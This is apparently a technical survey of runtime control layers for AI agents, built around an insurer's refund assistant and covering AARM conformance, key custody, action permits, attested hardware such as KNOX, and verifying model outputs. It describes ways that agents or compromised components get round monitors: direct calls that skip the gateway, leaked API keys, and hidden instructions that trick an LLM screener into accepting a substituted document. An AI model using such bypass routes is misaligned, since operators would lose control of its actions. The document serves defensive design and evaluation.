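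If the insurer hosts the model's weights on its own computers, the assistant may send prompts to a model server on the same machine or load the weights into its own memory. In the second case, an invocation is mostly arithmetic inside one program, so a sidecar or firewall has no network request to stop.

| Position of the layer | Hosted model | Self-hosted model on the agent's machine |
|---|---|---|
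| Library in the harness | Reads prompts and replies, but misses other programs' calls | The same |
| Gateway | Reads what the harness sends it, but misses direct calls unless a firewall blocks them | Works if the model server accepts requests only from the gateway |
| Sidecar with restricted outbound traffic | Stops direct calls from the agent | Misses calls that stay on the machine, unless local rules cover them |
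| Kernel | Can block the connection, but can't read an encrypted prompt | Can stop a program from opening the parameter files, but can't read later prompts |
| Hypervisor or firewall | Can block every route except the gateway's | Misses the call if agent and model share a virtual machine |

To close these gaps, the insurer can move the parameters to a separate server, let only the model server read them, and have the model server accept requests only from the layer. Self-hosting helps because the insurer controls both ends of the route and can even build the check into the model server. But these measures protect only that copy of the parameters, not any other open-weight model an employee runs.

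### The AARM specification

In Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM), Errico tries to define what products in this field must do. He developed the idea at the compliance-software company Vanta and published it in February 2026. Vanta has since donated it to the CSAI Foundation of the Cloud Security Alliance, a not-for-profit industry body (Cloud Security Alliance, *CSAI Foundation Announces Key Milestones to Secure the Agentic Control Plane*, 2026). Errico still leads the work.

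The Cloud Security Alliance's *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026) lists seven components. Action mediation intercepts the call, context accumulation keeps the session's history, and a policy engine decides what to do with the call. An approval service handles actions waiting for a person, and a deferral service handles those waiting for more information. The remaining two generate the signed receipts and export events to the operator's security tools.

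The policy engine can reach five decisions. For the claims assistant, they might look like this:

- ALLOW: pay the 180 euros as requested.
- DENY: refuse a refund of 5,000 euros.
- MODIFY: remove a medical detail from the payment reference, then pay.
- STEP_UP: ask an employee to approve a customer's third refund this month.
- DEFER: wait, because the payment lookup has not returned yet.

A deferred action must not go ahead when its time runs out, and actions that depend on it must wait too. If too many actions are waiting in one session, the system must deny new ones.

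Errico describes four architectures, three of which match positions described above: the gateway, the library and the kernel monitor. The fourth, vendor integration, is for agents such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot that run on someone else's servers, where the customer controls neither the code nor the network. The vendor checks the customer's policy service before running each tool, and the customer has to trust the vendor to do so every time.

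There are nine requirements. The six mandatory ones cover interception before execution, session context, policies that consider the user's intent, the five decisions, signed receipts and identity. The other three are recommendations: exporting events, limiting credentials to what each action needs, and measuring how far an action has strayed from the original request. For that measurement Errico suggests

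$$d(r_0, a_n) = 1 - \cos(\mathrm{embed}(r_0), \mathrm{embed}(a_n))$$

where $r_0$ is the request, $a_n$ is the current action, and "embed" turns each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A large distance could expose an assistant that starts reading personnel files during a refund. It is unlikely to expose a wrong account number, since two refund calls that differ only in a few digits have almost the same meaning.

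### What a vendor's claim of conformance establishes

Companies can call themselves "AARM Aligned", but "AARM Conformant" requires a review. *Vanta donates AARM to the Cloud Security Alliance* (Errico, 2026) describes the process. An AI agent interviews the vendor for about an hour and requires a screenshot or document for every "yes", and then the working group reviews the submission. The vendor also needs a product in production use and a recognised security certification. In April 2026, three of the 42 companies on the register were conformant.

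The label is better evidence than a vendor's own claim because a reviewer has examined documents showing that the product can intercept an action, refuse it and sign a record. However, the vendor selects those documents, and the Cloud Security Alliance, on its *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM) Working Group* page, invites members, including technology providers, to help shape the conformance requirements.

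The label is much weaker evidence that a layer cannot be bypassed. The Cloud Security Alliance edition of *Autonomous Action Runtime Management* (Errico, 2026) states that no action may bypass the layer. Yet it also recognises the library architecture, which it acknowledges may miss actions on paths without the library. In Errico's original paper, the tester checks interception by writing a rule that denies an action, submitting such an action, and confirming that nothing happens except a denial receipt. A product can pass this test while a forgotten script pays refunds directly, because the tester submits actions only to the layer.

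The original paper's comparison of architectures has the same bias. Errico rates the library's resistance to bypass as only medium and the kernel monitor's as very high, yet the library can conform on its own and the kernel monitor cannot, because the monitor lacks the context for decisions about intent. Conformance thus depends more on how well a product can judge the actions it receives than on whether it receives all of them.

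Airia (2026), a vendor that achieved conformance in August, announced that its gateway "intercepts every agent-initiated action before execution". The gateway can intercept only the actions that a customer's network forces through it, so the insurer would still have to test its own systems for paths that bypass it.

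## Making the layer the only holder of the keys

An operator can also leave the other routes open but make them useless by having each protected operation require a secret that only the layer holds. The people and programs that the layer restricts must not have a copy of the secret or be able to obtain a new one.

The secret may be an API key, a signing key locked in hardware, the key that decrypts a model's weights, or a permit for one exact action.

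### The provider's API key

The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) reports that many agent frameworks guide developers to keep API keys in unencrypted environment variables, which a program normally passes on to every program it starts. An agent that can run a shell command can therefore print the key. Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) point out in *CapSeal* that such an agent can both use the credential and reveal it.

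*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a design for healthcare agents in which a sidecar holds the model provider's API key and the agent's own container (an isolated set of processes) holds no keys. The agent sends its request to the sidecar, which adds the key, forwards the request and returns the reply. An attacker who takes over the agent can still send requests through the sidecar, within its limits on rate, destination and size, but cannot copy the key and keep using it after the operator shuts the agent down.

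With this arrangement, a direct call from the insurer's harness to the insurer's account at the model provider fails even without a firewall rule. But customer data can still leave. An attacker could put his own API key into a document that the assistant reads, with an instruction to send the customer's file to the same provider under that key, and the provider would accept the request. Keeping the insurer's key in the layer protects only what that key unlocks, so the insurer still needs network confinement for the data.

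The agent may also find a substitute for the missing key. Cloud servers often have their own identity, which programs on the server can use to request fresh credentials. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) therefore requires that the sandbox for agent code have no such identity. The code receives only the names of the available connections, and a separate vault holds the secrets. The paper's evaluation probed environment variables, 12 well-known credential locations and the cloud providers' metadata services from inside the sandbox. The insurer could run the same probes from its harness. It should also replace the old key when it installs the layer, because it can't know who has copied that key.

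### A signing key in hardware

The payment service could instead accept only refund orders that carry the layer's signature. If the layer keeps the signing key in ordinary memory, anyone who can read that memory can copy the key. A hardware keystore prevents this by generating the key internally and never outputting it. The layer sends the keystore the data to be signed and gets back a signature. The keystore may be a smart card, a security chip on the computer's main board (a TPM) or a larger hardware security module.

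In *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, Sambrook and Sovio (2026) describe such a system, which they built at Huawei for agents that sign code changes and documents. The agent asks an enforcement program for a signature, and the program passes the request to the keystore only after several checks. Their software can also connect the code-management tool Git directly to the keystore, which skips all the checks, so they warn that the two routes must never share a key. Hardware stops people from copying a key, but any program that can reach the device and unlock it can still use the key.

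*Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a separate hardware-held key for each service. This would limit the damage from such a side route to one service.

The hardware can also become a bottleneck. When 20 agents shared one physical TPM in Sambrook and Sovio's test, 67 of 100 signing calls failed, all because the agents' five-minute sessions had expired or their signing allowance had run out. The chip produced fewer than one signature every two seconds. If the insurer pays 4,000 refunds a day, it needs a signature only about every 22 seconds on average, so one chip could keep up outside busy periods, but it could not sign each of the assistant's twelve model invocations a second.

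### The decryption key for a model's weights

An insurer that hosts its own model can encrypt the weight files and give the decryption key only to the layer. An employee who copies the files then can't run the model on his workstation, unless he can download the same model elsewhere.

This key gives much coarser control than the payment credential, because a single decryption of the weights is enough for any number of invocations. The model server must therefore still accept requests only from the layer. The computer must also decrypt the weights before it can use them, so anyone who can read the server's memory can copy them. Specialised hardware can protect the memory and make the key's release depend on attestation of the loaded code.

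*A Framework for Execution-Time AI Governance*, a proposal on the European Commission's Futurium forum, applies the idea to each output instead. The control layer withholds "decryption keys, signing authority, or release tokens" until the output has met every condition. The post describes no implementation, but the layer would control every invocation through a model server if the server encrypted every reply without keeping a readable copy and only the layer could decrypt the replies.

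### A permit for one refund

Suppose the assistant has proposed the 180-euro refund and the layer's policy allows it. The layer first writes the action in canonical form, a single fixed way of writing it:

`{"account":"C-4471","amount_cents":18000,"currency":"EUR","operation":"refund","payment":"P-2093"}`

The field names are in alphabetical order and the amount is a whole number of cents, so the same refund always produces the same text. The account is the actual destination, not "the account on file". The layer computes the SHA-256 hash of this text, called the action digest, and signs a permit with these contents:

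| Field | Value | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Action digest | Hash of the text above | Paying another amount or account |
| Caller | The claims harness | Use by another program that copied the permit |
| Recipient | The payment service | Use at a different service |
| Policy version | 12 | Use after the insurer has changed its rules |
| Expiry | 60 seconds after issue | Use long after the decision |
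| Single-use number | A random number | Paying twice with one permit |

The harness sends the refund request and the permit to the payment service. The service verifies the layer's signature and authenticates the caller. It then converts the request it is about to carry out to canonical form, hashes it, and compares the hash with the digest in the permit. It must not rely on a description or hash supplied by the harness, since that could differ from the actual request. It then checks the recipient, policy version and expiry, confirms that the insurer has not revoked the permit, and looks up the single-use number.

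Two copies of the request may arrive at the same moment, and the service might find the number unused both times before marking it as used. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* therefore requires that checking the permit, using up the number and causing the effect happen in one transaction. Alternatively, the recipient can redeem the permit first and then apply an effect that is safe to repeat.

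*Agenra* (2026) proves that its system dispatches at most one call per permit, even if the tool fails, because it uses up the permit before the call. But if a payment succeeds and the confirmation is lost, the harness may ask for a new permit and pay again. *LEANGUARD* (2026) records a reservation before the tool runs, so that nobody can repeat a single-use operation while its outcome is unknown. Zheng and Yang add a second number that stays the same across retries of one refund. If the service has already completed the refund, it returns the earlier result instead of paying again.

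After the payment, the service signs an outcome record that contains the permit's details and the result. The permit alone shows only that the layer approved the refund.

A thief can do much less with a stolen permit than with a stolen API key. At most, the thief can send 180 euros to the customer who was already due to receive them. However, the receiving system has to check permits, and an outside payment provider may not offer this. In that case, the insurer can put its own small program in front of the provider to hold the only API key and check the permits. The guarantee then depends on that program and that key as much as on the layer.

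### Changes between approval and payment

Security engineers call the gap between a check and the action that relies on it "time of check to time of use". *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes how an agent can validate a file or web page, then act on a stale copy after the original has changed. That survey found only two papers devoted to the problem. One of them, *Mind the Gap* (2025), merges the checking and acting tools into one so that nothing can happen between the check and the action.

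A refund that waits for an employee's approval can't avoid the gap, but an exact permit removes some of the risk. If someone changes the account after approval, the payment service computes a different digest and refuses the request. The changed request would pass if the permit covered only "a refund by the claims assistant".

The digest doesn't cover changes outside the request, however. While the request waits, a call-centre employee may refund the same 180 euros by hand. The assistant's request would still match the one the layer approved, but paying it would refund the customer twice. *LEANGUARD* addresses this by tying a user's confirmation to both the exact proposal and a revision number of the relevant data. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) similarly ties authorisation to a trusted snapshot of the system's state. For the insurer, the permit would include the revision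 number of the customer's payment history, and the payment service would refuse to pay if the history had changed.

### Continuity and changes before the permit

A permit does not protect against changes made to the action before the layer issues the permit. In the alias example from *CONTINUITY*, the adapter that looks up the alias fills in an attacker's account after the gateway has approved the payment. If the layer issues the permit after this lookup, the permit names the attacker's account, and every later check succeeds.

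Zheng and Yang's prototype, Continuity, demands evidence for the translation itself. A directory that the operator trusts signs a statement $w$ that the alias stands for a particular account. Let $v$ be the destination before translation and $v'$ the destination after it. The verifier accepts the change only if

$$v = w.\mathrm{alias} \quad\text{and}\quad v' = w.\mathrm{resolved}.$$

It also checks that the statement is current and belongs to this task and this adapter. A compromised adapter cannot forge the directory's signature, so it cannot substitute another account.

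Continuity treats values from untrusted text in a similar way. An amount from a customer's invoice can enter a payment only with a signed release for that value, that field and that task. One of the prototype's rules permits amounts from 1 to 20,000 cents, so a release for the 180-euro refund, or 18,000 cents, would be within the limit. The verifier traces this evidence from the user's original authorisation to the final action, then issues a permit much like the insurer's.

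The threat model assumes an attacker who controls all outside content and everything the model proposes. The attacker can also take over a component such as the adapter and use its signing key, reorder or drop steps, reuse permits, present outdated rules or try to cause the effect by another path. But the attacker cannot break the cryptography, alter the verifier or the program that carries out the action, or obtain the keys that authorise tasks. The trusted computing base also includes the directory, the services that issue releases and the translation rules, so Continuity will pay the wrong account if the directory signs a wrong account number.

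For the evaluation, Zheng and Yang wrote 32 classes of fault, including substituted destinations, expired releases and reused permits. They placed each class in four settings (office e-mail, payments, software deployment and delegation between agents) and generated 20 variants per setting, which gives 2,560 attack instances. They ran them against Continuity and six simpler configurations:

| Configuration | Attack instances that caused a harmful effect |
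|---|---|
| No checks | 100% |
| List of permitted tools | 100% |
| Policy check at a gateway | 96.9% |
| Gateway check that also covers the origin of values | 84.4% |
| Permit for the final action | 81.3% |
| Gateway check and permit for the final action | 65.6% |
| Continuity | 0% |

The gateway and permit together fail so often because nothing checks what happens between them. Continuity also completed all 700 legitimate tasks and held all 200 ambiguous ones for review. Every legitimate task included a translated alias, so the prototype did not achieve its result by forbidding all changes.

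Zheng and Yang ran these deterministic tests on their own prototype. They inserted the attacks directly, called no language model and recorded the effects in an in-memory simulation. The percentages depend heavily on which faults they chose. For example, 65.6% is 84 of the 128 combinations of fault and setting, and a list with more reused permits and fewer faulty adapters would have made the simpler design look better. Zheng and Yang say that the zero is not an estimate of real-world risk. The tests are better evidence that each check does something, because removing almost any one check let some faults through again.

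Checking the evidence took a median of 4.21 milliseconds, and the whole process, from producing the evidence to carrying out the simulated action, took 7.17. Both figures exclude network delay and writes to permanent storage.

The most useful result for an operator comes from a negative control, a test in which the protection is expected to fail. Zheng and Yang gave the attacker a way to cause the harmful effect directly, without a permit. The effect occurred immediately, although every signature and permit check on the normal path still worked. The insurer's payment service has the same weakness if it accepts permits from the layer but still honours an old API key.

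### The confused deputy

A trusted component can misuse its authority on someone else's behalf even when nobody steals a key or changes an approved action. Hardy (1988) named this problem in *The Confused Deputy*, using a story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. A compiler there had permission to write files in its system directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory and which the compiler had permission to write to but the user did not.

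*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the equivalent for agents. Let $R$ be the set of pairs of a party and a resource that the party may use. A confused-deputy attack occurs when an agent uses a resource $t$ for a user and

$$(\text{user}, t) \notin R \quad\text{but}\quad (\text{agent}, t) \in R.$$

The insurer's layer is open to the same attack, since its credential can refund any customer's premium. If a customer asks for a refund of someone else's payment and the layer checks only that the assistant may issue refunds, it will sign a valid permit. It should also check that the customer is entitled to the refund.

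Even that may not be enough. In an example from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the task was read-only, and the finance agent's tool receives a valid credential and pays. The user may well have had the right to make that payment, but never asked for it. To prevent this, the layer has to receive the limits of the task, and every agent along the way has to pass them on intact.

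Sambrook and Sovio used their keystore to test this problem. They hid instructions in material that three language models read. Most of the instructions were meant to make the agent sign the wrong document. With the keystore in place but the checks switched off, attempts to substitute a document succeeded in 22% of trials, so locking up the key did not prevent its misuse. Over all 144 attack trials, the success rate fell from 18.1% without the checks to 0% with them. A quarter of those trials were attempts to steal the key, and for these the unprotected version kept it in an ordinary file.

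For these checks, the operator registers the hash of the document to be signed before the agent reads anything, and the enforcement program refuses to sign anything else. Correct code must therefore prevent every substitution, so the trials' result of zero successful substitutions mainly confirms that the code is correct. The rule fits the insurer poorly, because the assistant has to read the customer's message to learn which refund to propose.

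Without a registered hash, the system asks a person to approve the request. This also produced a rate of 0%, but no person took part. Requests in the attack trials timed out, which counts as a refusal, while the test program approved the legitimate request automatically. The result therefore doesn't show whether a busy employee would notice a substituted document. A language model that screened requests beforehand was easy to fool. When the user had asked for a signature on "contract.txt", the model blocked every substitute with an unrelated file name, but none in 60 trials when the attacker's file was called "contract_v2_final_approved.txt". When the user had named no document, it approved even the file with the unrelated name every time.

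The prototype can refuse a bad request, but its application log has no signatures or hash chain, so an outsider could not rely on it. Sambrook and Sovio say that production systems should add a record that outsiders can rely on.

Better permission checks also cannot prevent every leak. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proves that a monitor which ignores the content and quantity of data cannot prevent leaks to a destination that is both permitted and visible to outsiders. For example, a permit to e-mail one customer doesn't stop the assistant from including another customer's records. To prevent that, the layer would have to inspect the message itself.

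### Patents and drafts

Two documents from 2026 present permits as a general solution but report no tests. The US patent *Operational permit-receipt gate (ORPRG)* (Lee, 2026), owned by the company Gate of Remembrance, covers steps close to those in the refund example. An interceptor puts a request into canonical form, computes its digest, and lets it through only with a signed, current and unrevoked permit. The main claim includes the requirement that requests "must traverse the interceptor" but no way to enforce it. One dependent claim adds a token without which the external system refuses to act, and another adds protection against reuse. The patent office granted the patent in May 2026, but that decision concerns legal rights and is not evidence that the design is secure.

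*The Missing Protocol Layer for the Agentic Internet* (Das, 2026) proposes a similar scheme called "execution finality". The paper is an Internet-Draft, a working document that an individual can submit to the body that develops Internet standards, and its idea is patent-pending. A proposed action has no effect until a protected component validates it and issues an "Execution Handle", a permit for that action at one exit. The exit, called the "Finality Sink", checks the handle and recomputes the action's digest. Das claims that the Internet lacks a general layer of this kind but acknowledges that card payments already use cryptography to authorise individual transactions. The draft's time budget of 1 to 50 milliseconds for an agent's tool call is illustrative, not measured.

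Das says that a copied handle should be useless to anyone else, but the draft's sample code for the exit has no explicit step that authenticates whoever presents the handle. Das also recommends three modes for a gradual introduction. "Observe" mode blocks nothing, and "permissive" mode blocks invalid handles but allows actions that have no handle. A forgotten script that has never requested a handle would therefore keep working until the operator switched to "strict" mode.

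## Running the model and the layer in attested hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) protects a model's weights from an administrator who could otherwise read the server's memory, which encryption alone doesn't do. The processor encrypts and isolates an area of memory so that the machine's operating system and hypervisor cannot read or alter its contents. Intel's TDX protects a whole virtual machine this way, and a special mode of NVIDIA's H100, a graphics processor (GPU) for AI work, extends the protection to the model's computation.

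The insurer can put the layer and the model server into one protected virtual machine and give the decryption key only to that machine. Anyone using this copy of the model then has to go through the layer, because the model runs nowhere else. An administrator can switch the machine off but can't run the model without the layer.

### From launch to decryption key

Whoever holds the decryption key needs evidence that the machine requesting it contains the layer. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, describes how attestation supplies such evidence to people who audit a public agency's grant scoring. For the insurer, with the release of the key added, the procedure would be:

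1. The insurer builds an image of the virtual machine, including the layer and the model server, and publishes the expected measurement, the hash that this image should produce at launch.
2. When the virtual machine starts, the hardware records a hash $M$ of the code and settings that it loads. Any change to the layer changes $M$.
3. The key holder sends the machine a nonce, a random number that nobody has used before.
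4. The machine generates a key pair and keeps the private key in protected memory. The processor signs a report that contains $M$, the nonce and the public key.
5. The key holder checks the signature through a chain of certificates, in which the hardware maker vouches for the processor's signing key. It also checks that $M$ equals the expected measurement and that the nonce is the one it sent.
6. If everything matches, the key holder encrypts the weight key with the machine's public key. Only software inside this protected machine can decrypt it.

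Vinjam and Narukulla (2025), in *Separating Intelligence from Inference*, propose a similar key release for companies that ship licensed models to customers' computers. The company's server verifies a device's attestation and encrypts the weight key for that device, so a copied weight file is useless elsewhere. They focus on which device is asking and do not mention comparing its attestation with an expected measurement. That comparison is essential here because without it a licensed machine could run the model with the layer removed.

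If the insurer's own staff hold the key and choose the expected measurement, they can approve an image that has no layer. Bicakci sees the same conflict of interest in an agency that maintains its own list of approved measurements, and recommends that an independent body keep the list. An outside key holder would restrain the insurer's administrators as well as its software.

This controls model invocations but not refunds. To cover refunds too, the insurer could release the payment credential to the protected machine under the same conditions, so that no administrator or script outside it has a copy.

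### KNOX

The most complete design of this kind is *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026), a research prototype for regulators. The EU's AI Act requires member states to set up regulatory sandboxes, where companies test AI systems under supervision before selling them. *KNOX* runs an agent and a reference monitor inside Intel TDX, and runs the models' computation on a protected H100 GPU. Regulators get evidence of what the agent did, and the company doesn't have to show them its weights.

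Suppose a user asks the agent to summarise a report and e-mail the summary to an auditor. A planner model turns this request into an *attested policy manifest* before the agent reads any outside material. The manifest lists the expected tool calls in order, here one shell command and one e-mail, and sets four guards:

- The trajectory guard permits a call only if its tool, parameters and position match the plan. It compares hashes, so the proposed call $\alpha$ passes at position $j$ only if $H(\alpha) = H(e_j)$, where $e_j$ is the expected call.
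- The system-call guard permits only the operating-system services, files and resources that the planned tools need.
- The regulation guard asks another language model whether a disclosure complies with European data-protection law (GDPR) or the US health-privacy law HIPAA.
- The stop guard ends the run after a timeout, a resource limit or an outside signal.

A separate executor model then carries out the task. It reads the tools' outputs, which may contain an attacker's instructions, and proposes each tool call. The *attested reference monitor* checks the call against the manifest and runs the tool only if every applicable guard passes.

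The monitor records each call, check, result and refusal as a node in the *attested execution graph*. A hash chain fixes the contents and order of the nodes, and a second hash fixes how they branch when several agents work in parallel. KNOX signs statements about individual steps with a key generated inside the protected machine. One hardware report then covers the key and the whole graph.

| Attestation | What it binds together | What a verifier may conclude |
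|---|---|---|
| Policy manifest | User's request, tool requirements, regulations, plan and guards | The plan came from this request, and nobody replaced it later |
| Inference | Hashes of weights, input and output, with the GPU's own evidence | This model produced this output from this input |
| Monitor check | Proposed call, expected call, guards and verdict | The monitor checked the call before the tool could run |
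| Regulation judgment | The disclosure, legal text, judge model, its instructions and its answer | This judge gave this answer |
| Interrupt | State of the run, trigger and position | The run stopped here and the waiting call did not execute |
| Sub-task dispatch | Sub-tasks and their plans | The planner started exactly these agents |
| Execution graph | The two hashes of the graph and the public signing key | This protected machine ran what the graph records |

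A verifier recomputes the hashes, checks the hardware evidence, and confirms that each permitted call matches the manifest. She can do this offline, and several regulators can check the same evidence without trusting each other.

### How KNOX performed

Duddu and colleagues adapted InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks through hidden instructions, with 333 tools such as e-mail and shopping functions. The tools returned placeholder responses rather than acting on real services. The researchers used 400 test cases, which they also combined into tasks for up to six agents. Three open-weight models served as executors.

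The trajectory and stop guards made no errors, which is expected of exact comparisons and mainly confirms that the code works. The system-call tests are more informative. In 100 cases, the monitor alone prevented only 74% of the violations, because a compromised tool can make system calls while it runs and the monitor cannot inspect them. Filters in the operating-system kernel stopped the rest.

The regulation guard blocked every unlawful disclosure by Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-14B, but only 81.8% of those by Gemma-3-12B. It also blocked between 4% and 10% of the lawful disclosures, depending on the executor. The attestation doesn't guarantee that a judge model's answer is right, but it proves which model gave the answer, so a regulator can test that model separately.

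Producing the hardware report took 3 to 5 milliseconds. All four guards together added at most 0.42% to the running time, and no guard alone added more than 0.7%. These percentages are small partly because the tasks took seconds or minutes. They exclude the judge model's computation and the overhead of the protected hardware itself, which Duddu and colleagues estimate at under 7% from earlier benchmarks.

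KNOX would fit the insurer's claims assistant poorly. Its threat model assumes that an attacker can control outside material such as web pages and e-mails, but not the user's request. At the insurer, the customer writes the request and may be trying to cheat. The plan would also have to contain the exact account and amount before the assistant had looked them up. Duddu and colleagues accept that KNOX will block harmless departures from a plan, because in a sandbox the share of blocked actions is useful to the regulator. A company with customers waiting for refunds would find such blocking harder to accept.

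### What attestation leaves open

A measurement identifies code but doesn't show that the code is correct. If the insurer's policy sets the wrong refund limit, attestation proves only that the machine loaded the faulty policy. Bicakci makes the same point about a biased model or a badly designed scoring rubric. The usual response is to have outsiders inspect the code behind the expected measurement. Attestation makes their inspection more useful by showing that the machine is running the code they inspected.

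The measurement may also miss what the software sets up after launch. The Intel report covers the software loaded at launch, but KNOX derives its kernel filters separately for each request. Duddu and colleagues concede that the report alone cannot show that the filters were installed, and suggest adding the filters to the measurements. Until they do, they go too far in claiming that a verifier can confirm offline that the kernel enforced a ban on network access.

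The host can also restore old data. Software outside the protected machine usually controls its disk, so an administrator could shut the machine down and restart it from last week's copy of the disk. The code is the same, so the measurement still matches, and a new nonce shows only that the report is new. The restored copy might contain an older policy or lack the record that a permit for one refund was already used. A designer can keep a counter on a system that the administrator doesn't control and make the protected machine refuse any data older than the counter indicates. The key holder must also stop accepting the measurements of old software with known flaws.

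An operator can also destroy the evidence. In KNOX, a crash or forced shutdown discards the whole run held in memory, including its unfinished attestations. If the operator stops the machine just after the agent sends an e-mail, no one receives the graph for that run. Releasing a signed entry before each action would help preserve the evidence.

Verifiers also have to trust Intel's and NVIDIA's keys, firmware and hardware designs. Duddu and colleagues exclude attackers with physical access to the machine, yet researchers have published physical attacks that extract secrets from this kind of hardware. An attacker who extracted a signing key could produce reports for software that never ran in a protected machine. Duddu and colleagues say that KNOX's guarantees would hold once manufacturers have added defences.

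A company that wants to deceive its regulator has physical access to every server in its own data centre, so excluding physical attacks leaves out a likely attacker. The exclusion is easier to defend if an independent data centre houses the machine. Bicakci also suggests using hardware from several makers for important decisions, so that an attacker would have to break more than one design.

Zhou (2026) points out in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* that an agent in attested hardware can still acquire new tools unless another mechanism checks them. A customer of a hosted model also cannot attest the provider's servers without the provider's help. Bicakci cites a Microsoft service that runs models inside TDX and publishes its approved configurations. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* announces research on similar protection for model weights and users' data.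 Zhou nevertheless considers attested hardware unavailable for most hosted models.

### Certificates from a security chip

An operator without a TEE could have the computer's TPM chip certify each reply. In Vinjam and Narukulla's design, a program collects hashes of the request, the reply and the list of weight files, along with the time, the device and the software version. The TPM signs this data together with its record of the software the computer loaded at start-up. An auditor checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates and compares the start-up record with that of an approved system.

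The TPM does not run the model. It signs whatever hashes the program supplies, so if an attacker takes over that program after start-up, the TPM will certify a reply that the model never produced. The TPM that Sambrook and Sovio tested was also too slow to keep up with the claims assistant's invocations. KNOX avoids this bottleneck by using the hardware to certify a signing key in protected memory. Signing with that key takes about a tenth of a millisecond.

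### Running the model again

Re-running an invocation and comparing the outputs is another way to check that the declared model produced a reply. Like the proofs discussed below, this only provides evidence. It doesn't stop anyone from running the model without the layer or show that a proposed refund was permissible.

The comparison is hard because a model can give different replies to the same request. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. Model servers process requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order. When two tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply may then differ. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) notes that hosted models vary for this reason even at temperature 0, the setting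 that removes deliberate randomness. A local model that handled one request at a time with a fixed random seed repeated its output exactly.

Engineers can remove the variation or tolerate it. *EigenAI* (2026) controls the hardware and software so tightly that honest re-runs match bit for bit, so the parties can settle a dispute by comparing them. *LLM-42* (2026) lets a server generate text normally, recomputes it in a fixed order, and rolls back any tokens that differ. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) instead compares each token with the predictions of a trusted copy of the model that uses the same random seed. Within 300 tokens, this distinguished the full model almost perfectly from a version with its weights compressed to 4 bits, which is cheaper to run. The provider has no extra costs, but the checker needs the weights, the full prompt and the seed.

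A few re-runs can also say something about all the others. Suppose a substitute model gives a detectably different answer on a share $\epsilon$ of prompts. It passes $n$ independent tests with probability $(1-\epsilon)^n$. If it does pass them all, a checker who accepts a risk $\alpha$ of being wrong can conclude, as Zhou shows, that

$$\epsilon \le 1 - \alpha^{1/n}.$$

With 200 tests and $\alpha = 0.01$, the substitute differs detectably on at most 2.3% of prompts. This holds only if the tests are a random sample of real use and the provider can't recognise them.

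It also requires a test that can tell two models apart. Zhou measured how closely nine models from seven providers repeated their own answers, on a scale where 1 means identical text. The scores ranged from 0.169 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.987 for Claude Haiku 4.5. For prose, Zhou sets the passing score at 0.10. The average match across providers is 0.114, which is above the passing score, so this test would often accept a substitute. Zhou mistakenly describes 0.114 as well below the passing score. Zhou then combines four measures of similarity, partly because no single threshold worked well.

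Re-running an agent is also risky because its tools may act again. *NovaFabric* (2026) replays recorded runs using stored model replies instead of new ones. None of its ten replays called a model, but the tool calls went to the live environment, and only two replays completed. The insurer would have to disconnect the payment service before replaying a refund, or it might pay the customer twice.

### Proving the computation

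A cryptographic proof lets a checker confirm a reply without having the weights or re-running the model. Unlike attestation, it doesn't require trusting a chip maker. The provider publishes a commitment, which is a fingerprint that fixes the weights, and attaches to each reply a proof that those weights produced it from the given prompt. If the proof reveals nothing about the weights, it is a zero-knowledge proof.

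The computation needed for such proofs has fallen quickly. In April 2026, Bicakci called them computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters. In November, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reported proving a 32-billion-parameter model on one GPU. The same month, Anthropic released FlashProve, which it had tested on a 400-billion-parameter model (Help Net Security, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, 2026). According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), an earlier system called VerInf needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of that model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured the older system zkLLM for comparison.

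| System | Model | Speed of proving | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 s for one inference | 183 kB | 2.4 s |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 135 MiB | 19 s on one processor core |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (400B) | About 110 tokens per second | 18.8 MB for 1,024 tokens | 17 s on 24 threads |

The models and machines differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the systems. Proving still takes far more computing time than ordinary use. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a text as its own software takes to compute it, and FlashProve needs roughly 70 to 95 times the GPU time of standard serving software. Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents. Proving all of the insurer's million daily invocations would cost $64,000 a day if each were that long, so proving a sample or only the disputed replies is more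 realistic.

The systems also prove a slightly different model from the one most providers run. Their proofs cover exact integer arithmetic, while ordinary servers use rounded decimals. Solberg's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. In FlashProve's tests, none of 192 ordinary replies matched the integer model's first choice at every position (Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*). An honest provider would therefore have to serve the integer version or accept a looser check.

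Each system also has specific limits. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg intends them for open-weight models. FlashProve hides the weights but handles at most 1,024 tokens, and Anthropic warns that proving time could leak information about the weights. Solberg notes that a FlashProve proof checks only one generated token by default. An optional setting checks every token, but against a looser standard.

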